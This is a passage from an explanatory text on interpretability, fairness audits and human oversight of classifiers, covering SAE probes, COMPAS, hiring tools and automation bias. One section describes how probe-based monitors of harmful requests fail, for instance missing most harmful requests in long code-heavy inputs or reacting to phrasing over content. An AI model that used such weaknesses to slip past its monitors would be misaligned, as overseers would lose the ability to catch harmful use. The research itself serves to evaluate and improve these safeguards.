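If SAE features correspond to the concepts a language model uses, a classifier built on a few of them should need less data and rely less on quirks of its training set. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two categories. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression with and without first compressing the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network.

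In most comparisons, the researchers imagined someone who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data and then measures it on the test set. They asked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the result. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe scored best on validation for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding it to the options slightly lowered the average test AUC.

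The researchers had expected SAEs to be more useful in harder conditions, so they created four:

- as few as 2 training examples
- categories as unequal as 5% and 95%
- up to half of the training labels flipped at random
- test texts that differed from the training texts, for example in another language

SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in the first two conditions. With flipped labels or changed texts, validation data would be a poor guide, so the researchers compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression on the raw activations. Logistic regression did better on average.

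For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. Its name referred to living rooms, but it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Names can also be plainly wrong. A feature that recognized places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 had the description "names of researchers and scientific authors".

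The names did help a little with pruning. On three tasks with changed texts, a language model ranked eight features by how relevant their descriptions sounded, and the researchers dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than it had fallen when the texts changed. The third task seemed to need all eight features.

They were more useful for finding faults in the data. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a feature for full stops separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended with one. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that an ordinary probe could have exposed this too. When they ran one on millions of words of other text, it responded most to punctuation. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found SAE features useful for this purpose. Their SAE probes detected harmful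 intent worse than ordinary linear probes on new data, and the team gave SAE research lower priority. But the features quickly revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which the team then removed.

### Replies to the negative results

Peng and colleagues think that these studies tested SAEs on the wrong task. Someone who already knows the concept can label examples and train a probe directly, and using an SAE instead can only lose information. But a researcher asking which concepts predict clicks on news headlines has nothing to label yet, and an SAE supplies thousands of candidates. This distinction fits the evidence fairly well, since an SAE helped to find faults that nobody had thought of.

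The candidate features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds may not be the network's own. Researchers can test SAEs on artificial activations built from features they have chosen. When Korznikov and colleagues made some of these features much more common than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. The best design recovered 43%. The SAEs mostly missed the rare features, which is a problem for anyone using them to look for rare faults.

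They then trained SAEs on real activations while keeping parts of them at or near their random starting values. The features of these partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for how well a name described them, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A sensible name is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has discovered anything about how the network works.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) reproduced the gap between SAEs and ordinary probes on artificial data, so the gap isn't just noise from testing on real language models. Probes reached an F1 of 0.974 and the best SAE about 0.88, where F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that the gap doesn't vindicate probes, because they can also fail on unfamiliar data when a network represents more concepts than it has activations. It proposes replacing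 SAEs with sparse coding, which also learns a list of directions but searches for the best combination separately for each input.

### How probes flag harmful requests

AI companies now use probes to monitor what people ask their language models. Developers train a probe on requests labelled harmful or harmless. They run the language model on each request and record the activations at one layer for every token, which is a word or part of a word. For the simplest probe, they average these activations over the tokens and fit a logistic regression to the result. Training the probe doesn't change the language model's weights.

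Running the probe takes almost no extra computation, because the language model already computes the activations to write its answer. Having a second language model read every request instead can double the cost. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that their best probes came close to the accuracy of language models used this way, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

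Probes and language models also work well together. The probe classifies the clear cases, and the uncertain ones, about 8% in one of Google's tests, go to a language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system built by Anthropic. A linear probe screens all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a stage that uses more computation. The system needs about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier version without probes, and it flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

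Kramár and colleagues found a serious weakness when inputs grew longer than those in training. They trained most of their probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks using only short inputs, then tested them on very long ones made up largely of computer code:

| Classifier | Short harmful inputs missed | Long harmful inputs missed | Long ordinary inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
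| Probe with a learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Learned average, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| New design, trained on short inputs | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every harmful request in the long inputs. In a plain average, each token counts for less as the input gets longer, so a rule fitted to short inputs doesn't suit long ones. The new design averages ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. Training on long inputs also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much.

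### Harmful, or only harmful-sounding?

A probe can also work well on familiar data because the harmful examples look different from the harmless ones. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on public collections of harmful and ordinary requests and got more than 98% right on held-out requests from the same collections. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases got 84% to 100% right, usually over 95%.

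This comparison shows that the task doesn't require information about meaning, though the probes might still have used some. Wang and colleagues' next experiment is better evidence of what the probes learned. They had a language model replace the harmful content of each request but keep its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". One probe, trained on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, classified only 20.6% of these rewritten requests as harmless. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the figure rose to 96.0%. The probe had evidently learned the phrasing of harmful requests as well as, or instead of, their content.

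*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, October 2026) reported a more favourable test with a similar warning. The training data was XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" On kinds of prompt left out of training, probes for four language models had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier given only the text, so the probes used more than vocabulary.

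Tsatsos then ran the same probes on prompts from other sources. At the default threshold, a predicted probability of 0.5, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of the prompts that only sounded harmful. The AUC for separating the harmful-sounding prompts from the toxic ones fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm.

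These figures come from small research probes with an untuned threshold, so they don't apply directly to a company's system. They also don't conflict with Anthropic's 0.05%, which is a share of all traffic. If one request in 1,000 were harmless but alarming, a filter that flagged 40% of those and nothing else would flag only 0.04% of traffic, but it would still often flag the nurses, novelists and security engineers who write such requests.

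Moving the threshold isn't a simple fix, because the same score means different things on different data. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts from the other source.

### Why a good prediction doesn't identify the property

People name a probe after its label, but training only finds a direction that separates two sets of examples. If the harmful examples are also blunter, use more alarming words and concern different topics, a direction for any of these differences also separates the sets. The lender's data posed the same problem with just two columns, missed payments and reminder letters. A probe has far more possible stand-ins for its label, because it can recover a great many properties of a text from the thousands of activations in a language model's layer.

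A probe's success therefore shows that the activations contain information correlated with the label. To show more, researchers have to break the correlation, as Wang and colleagues did with the bread. Changing the activations along the probe's direction instead tests whether the model's behaviour depends on that direction. Bajwa and Poesio's results suggest that how well a direction detects the label can be a poor guide to how much the behaviour depends on it.

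Even a real improvement in a probe's accuracy may have little to do with the property the probe is named after. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction after each request that told the language model to classify it, and read the activations there. On datasets left out of training, this raised the AUC of a probe on Llama-3.1-8B by an average of 3.8 points when the categories were "malicious" and "benign", and by 3.6 points when they were just "A" and "B", with no explanation of what either meant. David and Fomin therefore do not claim that their probe reads true harmfulness.

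This may not matter much for a first filter, because a false alarm only sends the request to a slower check. It matters more if someone cites the probe's score as evidence of what a user intended or what the language model understood.

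## What can an outside auditor establish?

Researchers who train a probe have a copy of the language model and can read its activations. An outside auditor, who neither built the classifier nor works for its owner, usually has less to go on. What the auditor can learn about the classifier's logic depends on the kind of access:

| Access | What an auditor can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
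| Recorded scores and outcomes | How often the classifier is wrong, and for which groups | Which features produced the scores |
| Running the classifier on chosen cases | How the output changes when one feature changes | Faults in cases the auditor didn't try |
| The model, its training data and its documents | What the formula contains, where the labels came from and whether another model would do as well | Often, why a pattern exists in the world |

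### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

The best-known outside audit relied only on records. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica investigated whether COMPAS, the secret risk score that a two-feature formula later matched, was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that owned COMPAS and is now called equivant, gave ProPublica the basics of the formula, which included education and employment, but did not share the calculations.

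ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Through a public records request, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. (In a sample of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong.) A person counted as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. For 7,214 people the reporters had enough records to tell, and they treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending:

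| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders who scored 5 or more | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders who scored below 5 | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those scoring 5 or more who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica drew its conclusion from the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high score, and white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black ones to get a low score. Some critics thought 5 was too low a threshold, but when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

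In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Its defence is that, as the last row of the table shows, a score of 5 or more meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, so a judge who relied on it would not misjudge one group more than the other. Both equivant and ProPublica described the table correctly.

### Why the group measures conflict

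Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out the measures that the two sides were using, along with two related ones:

- Calibration means that people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend, whichever group they belong to.
- Predictive parity means that the positive predictive value (PPV) is the same in each group. The PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, or one minus the false discovery rate.
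- Error rate balance means that the groups have the same false positive rate (FPR) and the same false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of reoffenders whom the classifier misses.
- Statistical parity means that the classifier flags the same share of each group.

COMPAS roughly satisfied calibration and predictive parity but failed error rate balance. It also failed statistical parity, since it flagged 59% of the Black defendants and 35% of the white ones. Chouldechova considers statistical parity hard to justify for predicting crime, though it may suit hiring or university admissions.

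No change to COMPAS could have satisfied both ProPublica and its owner as long as the groups' rates of reoffending differed. To see why, take a group of N people, of whom a share p reoffend. The classifier correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the N × (1 − p) people who don't reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

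If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the classifier never flags anyone wrongly.

Suppose a classifier has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the classifier catches 300. For 60% of its flags to be right, it must also flag 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, 250 people reoffend and the classifier catches 150. It then wrongly flags 100 of the 750 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of about 13%.

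The designers could raise the second group's false positive rate to 40% by flagging another 200 people who won't reoffend. Only 150 of that group's 450 flags would then be right, so a flag would mean a 60% chance of reoffending in the first group and 33% in the second. A judge would have to know the defendant's group to interpret the score.

Which measure matters more depends on what follows from a flag. Chouldechova works through a policy that gives everyone with a high score the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is then

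(maximum − minimum) × difference in false positive rates

If a low score led to a one-month sentence and a high score to a six-month sentence, then at the error rates ProPublica found, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about 1.1 months longer on average than their white counterparts. If a high score led to a place in a treatment program instead, the same difference in error rates would give a larger share of these Black defendants the benefit.

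All these figures use arrests as the measure of offending. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects policing. An auditor with only scores and arrests can't determine how large that part is.

### Guessing the hidden formula

Unequal error rates don't show that a formula uses race or a proxy for it. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in the preprint of *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger and nobody else. Its false positive rate in the Broward County data was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, because they were younger on average.

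ProPublica had tried to control for such differences. It fitted a logistic regression to predict which defendants would score 5 or more, using their race, age, sex and earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether they later reoffended. The coefficient for being Black was still 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a high score by about 1.6. ProPublica reported this as a 45% higher chance.

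That weight is only meaningful if the regression handles the other features properly. The regression put age into three brackets (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) and applied the same adjustment to everyone in a bracket. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue that COMPAS treats age quite differently.

The auditors started from the company's guide for practitioners, which gives the score as a weighted sum. Only two inputs, the defendant's age and age at first arrest, can lower the score. People with no earlier record should therefore have the lowest scores for their age. If the guide is right, those scores should fall on a straight line when plotted against age.

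The raw score for general reoffending, which the company converts to the scale from 1 to 10, fell with age along a bent line. It dropped by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.033 a year from there to 50, and 0.021 a year after that. On this estimate, a 27-year-old scores about 0.34 points higher than an otherwise identical 33-year-old. The median ages of the Black and white defendants were 27 and 33, respectively. Because ProPublica's regression put both ages in its middle bracket, it couldn't attribute the difference to age and may have attributed it to race.

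Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from every score and tried to predict what was left. With boosted trees, the typical error was 0.521 points without race and 0.506 with it. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history, and that ProPublica's finding did not follow from its data.

This is a serious objection to the regression, but the evidence for the new conclusion is weaker. The researchers had none of the questionnaire answers about education, work or drug use. They reasoned that race would act as a proxy for those answers if they mattered, and adding it improved the predictions little. But a small drop in the typical error can correspond to a sizeable effect. In their linear model, adding race reduced the error from 0.573 to 0.562. If race were a single yes-or-no feature, true of half the defendants and unrelated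 to everything else, that drop would correspond to a gap of about 0.22 points, the same as making a young defendant four years younger.

The reconstruction had its own mistakes. The preprint stated that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age, but ProPublica's published results show the three age brackets. The final version corrected this. The company pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. They had described the link between the scores and criminal history as weak, but found it somewhat clearer when they switched to arrests.

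Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, also quote the company's reply about age. The company called the formula in its guide "clearly informal" and said the guide was not the place to discuss how it transforms variables. They take this as a sign that the company does use a nonlinear age term, which seems likely, but the reply doesn't confirm it.

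An auditor who has to guess the form of a hidden function can be wrong in ways that nobody outside the company can check. ProPublica had published its data and code, so others could find the weakness in its regression. Outsiders cannot check the age curve in this way, and Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

### Hiring tools that pass on average

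Some laws now require audits, such as New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which covers bias in certain automated hiring tools. The usual test is the impact ratio, which Alcarva applied to loans. For a hiring tool, it divides the rate at which the tool recommends members of one group by the rate for the group it recommends most often. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant.

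The result depends on which applications the auditor counts together. Sarah Bana, a co-author of a large study of hiring tools, gave an example in Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, of a model that favours one group for warehouse jobs and another for finance jobs. With made-up numbers, it might look like this:

| | Warehouse job | Finance job | Both together |
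|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, recommended | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Group B, recommended | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The tool fails the test for each job and passes perfectly overall.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found a milder version of this in real decisions. They studied 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played pymetrics' online games, which are meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each job, the company trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random players in its database. Applicants who scored below 0.5 were not recommended, and probably no human ever looked at their applications.

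Overall, the classifiers recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. An earlier analysis by pymetrics had also found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 17.6% showed adverse impact. With hundreds of tests, some positions will fail by chance, and correcting for this lowered the share to 10.6%.

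Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black candidates. For Asian candidates, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and these positions received 15% of all applications from Asian candidates. If the classifiers for the positions with adverse impact had recommended Black and Asian candidates at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

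The true numbers may be higher, because more than 60% of applicants didn't report belonging to any of the four racial groups in the study. But adverse impact doesn't by itself make a tool illegal or inaccurate. The researchers had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, and they couldn't tell whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory tool that served employers equally well. Stanford University (2026) reports that the researchers don't yet know why the tools are biased.

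New York's guidance doesn't deal with this problem. According to Bommasani and colleagues, a vendor can give an auditor data from many employers, and the city's worked example seems to merge all of it before calculating the ratios. A tool like the one in the warehouse example could therefore pass. Bommasani and colleagues also cite research showing that employers have discretion over whether the law applies to them, so the lack of a published audit doesn't show that an employer has broken it. Bana thinks the legal risk lies with the employer rather than the vendor. If so, a vendor's clean overall result gives an employer little protection.

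Records from many employers also showed that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. An audit of a single employer could not have found this. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor session can affect many applications.

### Running the classifier on chosen cases

The records couldn't show whether these people had applied for the wrong jobs. To find out, Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and got results for 939. Each of the 939 received recommendations from at least 52 models. Still, when the researchers simulated people applying to a plausible range of positions, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been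 independent.

Running the classifier would also have settled much of the argument about COMPAS. An auditor could have entered the same questionnaire answers with every age from 18 to 70 and plotted the scores, much as reporters tested Rotterdam's welfare model. The owner can keep the data and the model during such tests, as Amsterdam did when its welfare classifier was tested remotely.

An auditor can try only a limited number of cases. If a fault affects one case in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random cases has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. In 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that running a system and looking at its outputs is not enough, partly for this reason. With access to the weights, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures. They can also study the activations or retrain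 the system to see what it can do. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have documents, code and information about the training data, with legal and technical safeguards against leaks.

Their paper is mainly about large AI systems, which have an enormous number of possible inputs. For a small model with a dozen features, an auditor who can run it freely may be able to work out nearly everything about its formula. Even then, the auditor can't tell from the outputs who chose the label or what a code of 0 meant to the clerk who entered it.

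### The model, its data and its documents

An auditor who has the model may still be unable to answer the question that matters. The Rotterdam reporters had the model but no labels, so they couldn't compare error rates between groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found the health algorithm's fault without reading its code, and they had enough data to show that a better label was available.

Checking how a company builds its models also doesn't replace checking what they do in use. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact among real applicants. The seven models may have been among those that worked well, or the people who applied may have differed from those in the company's tests.

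An explanation supplied by the audited party can mislead an auditor, so it is no substitute for testing the classifier.

Most outside auditors can't get this much access unless someone makes the owner grant it. Pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto the research. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their results will discourage other vendors from doing the same, and suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the European Union has done for very large online platforms. Public bodies can act before such a law exists, through their contracts with vendors. Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend that these contracts guarantee independent testing and access to documentation, incident reports and change logs.

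## Do human overseers catch a classifier's errors?

Outside audits are occasional, but a classifier may make thousands of decisions a day, so many organizations have a person review each output and decide whether to follow it. Reviewers can improve the results only if they have information that the model lacks, or at least make different mistakes from it. They also need to be able to tell which outputs are wrong, and to have enough time to check them and the authority to overrule them.

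Suppose a lender's classifier is right about 800 of 1,000 applicants. A loan officer overrules 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The officer fixes 120 mistakes and makes 80 new ones, a net gain of 40. If the lender buys a better classifier that is right about 950 applicants, the same officer fixes 30 mistakes and makes 95. In general, the officer helps only if

share of wrong answers overruled / share of right answers overruled > accuracy / (1 − accuracy)

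At 80% accuracy the ratio on the left has to exceed 4, and at 95% it has to exceed 19. So a reviewer has to be far more selective with an accurate classifier than with an inaccurate one.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's advice without properly checking it. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject advice that deserves trust. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines overreliance as the share of a system's wrong answers that people accept. Underreliance is the rejection of right answers. The loan officer accepts 40% of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the right ones. The overall share of advice that people follow can't show which problem they have, because someone who follows 90% of it may be rejecting only right answers.

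### Are people and AI better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each one measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well they did it together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But it usually did worse than whichever of the two was better:

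| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

One of the experiments shows the pattern in two tasks that used the same interface and an AI accuracy of 73%. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review works best when the reviewers are more accurate than the classifier, which is also when an organization has the least reason to buy a classifier.

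The results varied widely between experiments, and many participants were online workers or students rather than professionals. The comparison also covers only task performance, and an organization may want a person involved for other reasons, such as giving applicants someone to complain to.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision on every case. A different arrangement sends people only the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by a language model. An AI checker correctly classified 87.7% of them as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker only 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to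 people raised the overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing them the evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3%. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, which probably inflates the result slightly. The evidence also stopped helping as the raters got more practice.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) then tested the idea on a wider range of questions, including science, long documents and spotting deception, and the gain almost vanished. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right 68.9% of the time alone and 69.3% when people answered some of the questions. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect choice between the two would have reached only about 78%. The model's confidence did little to identify those questions, since it was about as confident when wrong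 as when right.

### Seeing how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can read the model. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. The model predicted a price rather than a category, but its formula was a weighted sum like the lender's. Some participants saw a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, while others saw one with eight, and only some could read the weights. The researchers picked apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, so in nearly every comparison the groups differed only in how the model looked.

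In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who could read the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who were shown the eight-feature model as a black box, even though both groups would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model's prediction.

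The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms there were. The researchers therefore invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could read the weights gave price estimates closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US median, had the same result.

In the next two experiments, the disadvantage of readable weights disappeared when participants had to price every apartment before they saw the model, and essentially disappeared when a red warning pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The earlier participants had probably been too busy with the weights to look properly at the apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend asking people for their own judgment first and warning them about unusual cases. Asking first is easy,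 but warnings are harder to write outside the laboratory, because the researchers wrote theirs already knowing what was wrong with the model.

The size of a readable model also matters. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with 1,000 people. As the number of operations grew, participants became less accurate at working out a model's output and at predicting how a small change to the input would affect it.

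Whether rules or weights are easier to use seems to depend on the data. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict the output of a small neural network, in a total of 27,600 trials. Participants were given weights, a decision tree or both, each approximating the network. Weights helped most for judging wine quality, where the features had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most for classifying mushrooms, where the effects weren't linear. People could use a decision tree well while looking at it, but later found it harder to recall than weights. In both datasets, they found it harder to say what change would reverse the network's output than to predict that output.

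A loan officer needs that second skill to advise a refused applicant. Noticing that the model is wrong is a different skill from either of these, and the apartment experiments show that people can get worse at it while getting better at the other kind of task.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations people can check

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither showing an explanation nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. Many individual studies had reported that explanations helped, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that the AI in those studies was usually much better than the people. In one study, people alone spotted fake reviews with 51.1% accuracy, the AI alone with 87.0%, and the two together with 74.6%. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often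 will raise their score, whether or not they understand the explanation.

Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In one task, participants judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw its answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. People who also saw the most influential words, highlighted using LIME, were right 88% of the time. The explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Explanations that one of the researchers wrote by hand did no better.

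Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI misclassified one, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so the mistakes may have been obvious enough to make them wary.

Newer explanations written by language models seem to have the same problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, but much of the increase was in cases where the AI was wrong, and accuracy hardly changed. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of support on a visual reasoning task. Most of the benefit came from showing people the AI's prediction, and adding further information made no significant difference.

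Vasconcelos and colleagues think that people often accept wrong answers because checking them is too much work. To test this, they asked 731 people to find the right exit from mazes with help from an AI that was wrong a fifth of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Seeing the path didn't reduce overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it did in mazes of 50 by 50, because tracing a line is much easier than solving a maze that large. Written directions such as "left, up, right" helped less than a drawn line. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right.

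So an explanation can help if it shows the error and makes checking take much less effort than doing the task from scratch. The researchers made sure the errors were visible by drawing the wrong paths through walls. Jain and colleagues saw something similar with fact-checking. Raters who saw the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence relied on it too much. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations did not, because they could read the quotations and decide for themselves.

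Most feature attributions offer nothing like this. If a loan officer reads that missed payments added 0.35 to an applicant's risk, the officer can usefully check whether the applicant missed those payments. But the 0.35 doesn't show whether the applicant will default, and it would look equally convincing if the prediction were wrong.

### Do professionals resist a discriminatory classifier?

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with people who make hiring and lending decisions for a living. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained random forests to predict who would do well. The "fair" versions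 used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" versions also used gender and nationality, and they favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

Next, 1,411 professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no advice, a third had advice from a fair system and a third had advice from a generic one. The advice included a LIME-based grade for each of the applicant's characteristics. The researchers had told the professionals that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate.

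The professionals followed both systems equally often, but neither very much. They chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, even when that applicant's overall grade was two steps higher. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But this reluctance did not prevent discrimination. Without advice, the professionals somewhat favoured women and Germans. With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. People who ignore much of a system's advice reduce its influence, but its bias still affects their decisions unless the advice they ignore is the biased part.

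The professionals had a financial reason to follow the generic system's recommendations. They earned more if the applicants they picked did well, and the generic system predicted this more accurately (91.7% against 84.5% in the lending task, measured by cross-validation without a separate test set). The experiment is therefore better evidence about what people do when fairness costs them money than about whether they can recognize a biased recommendation.

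That situation is realistic, though. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the system, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. A reviewer who gets no feedback can hardly learn which outputs to distrust. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organizations should stop relying on individual reviewers alone and should monitor the outcomes of reviewers' decisions.

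### What caseworkers do with a risk score

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county introduced a model that uses 460 features from past records to estimate whether a child will be removed from home within two years. The model converts this estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Children with a score below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and children with a score of 20 had a 35% chance.

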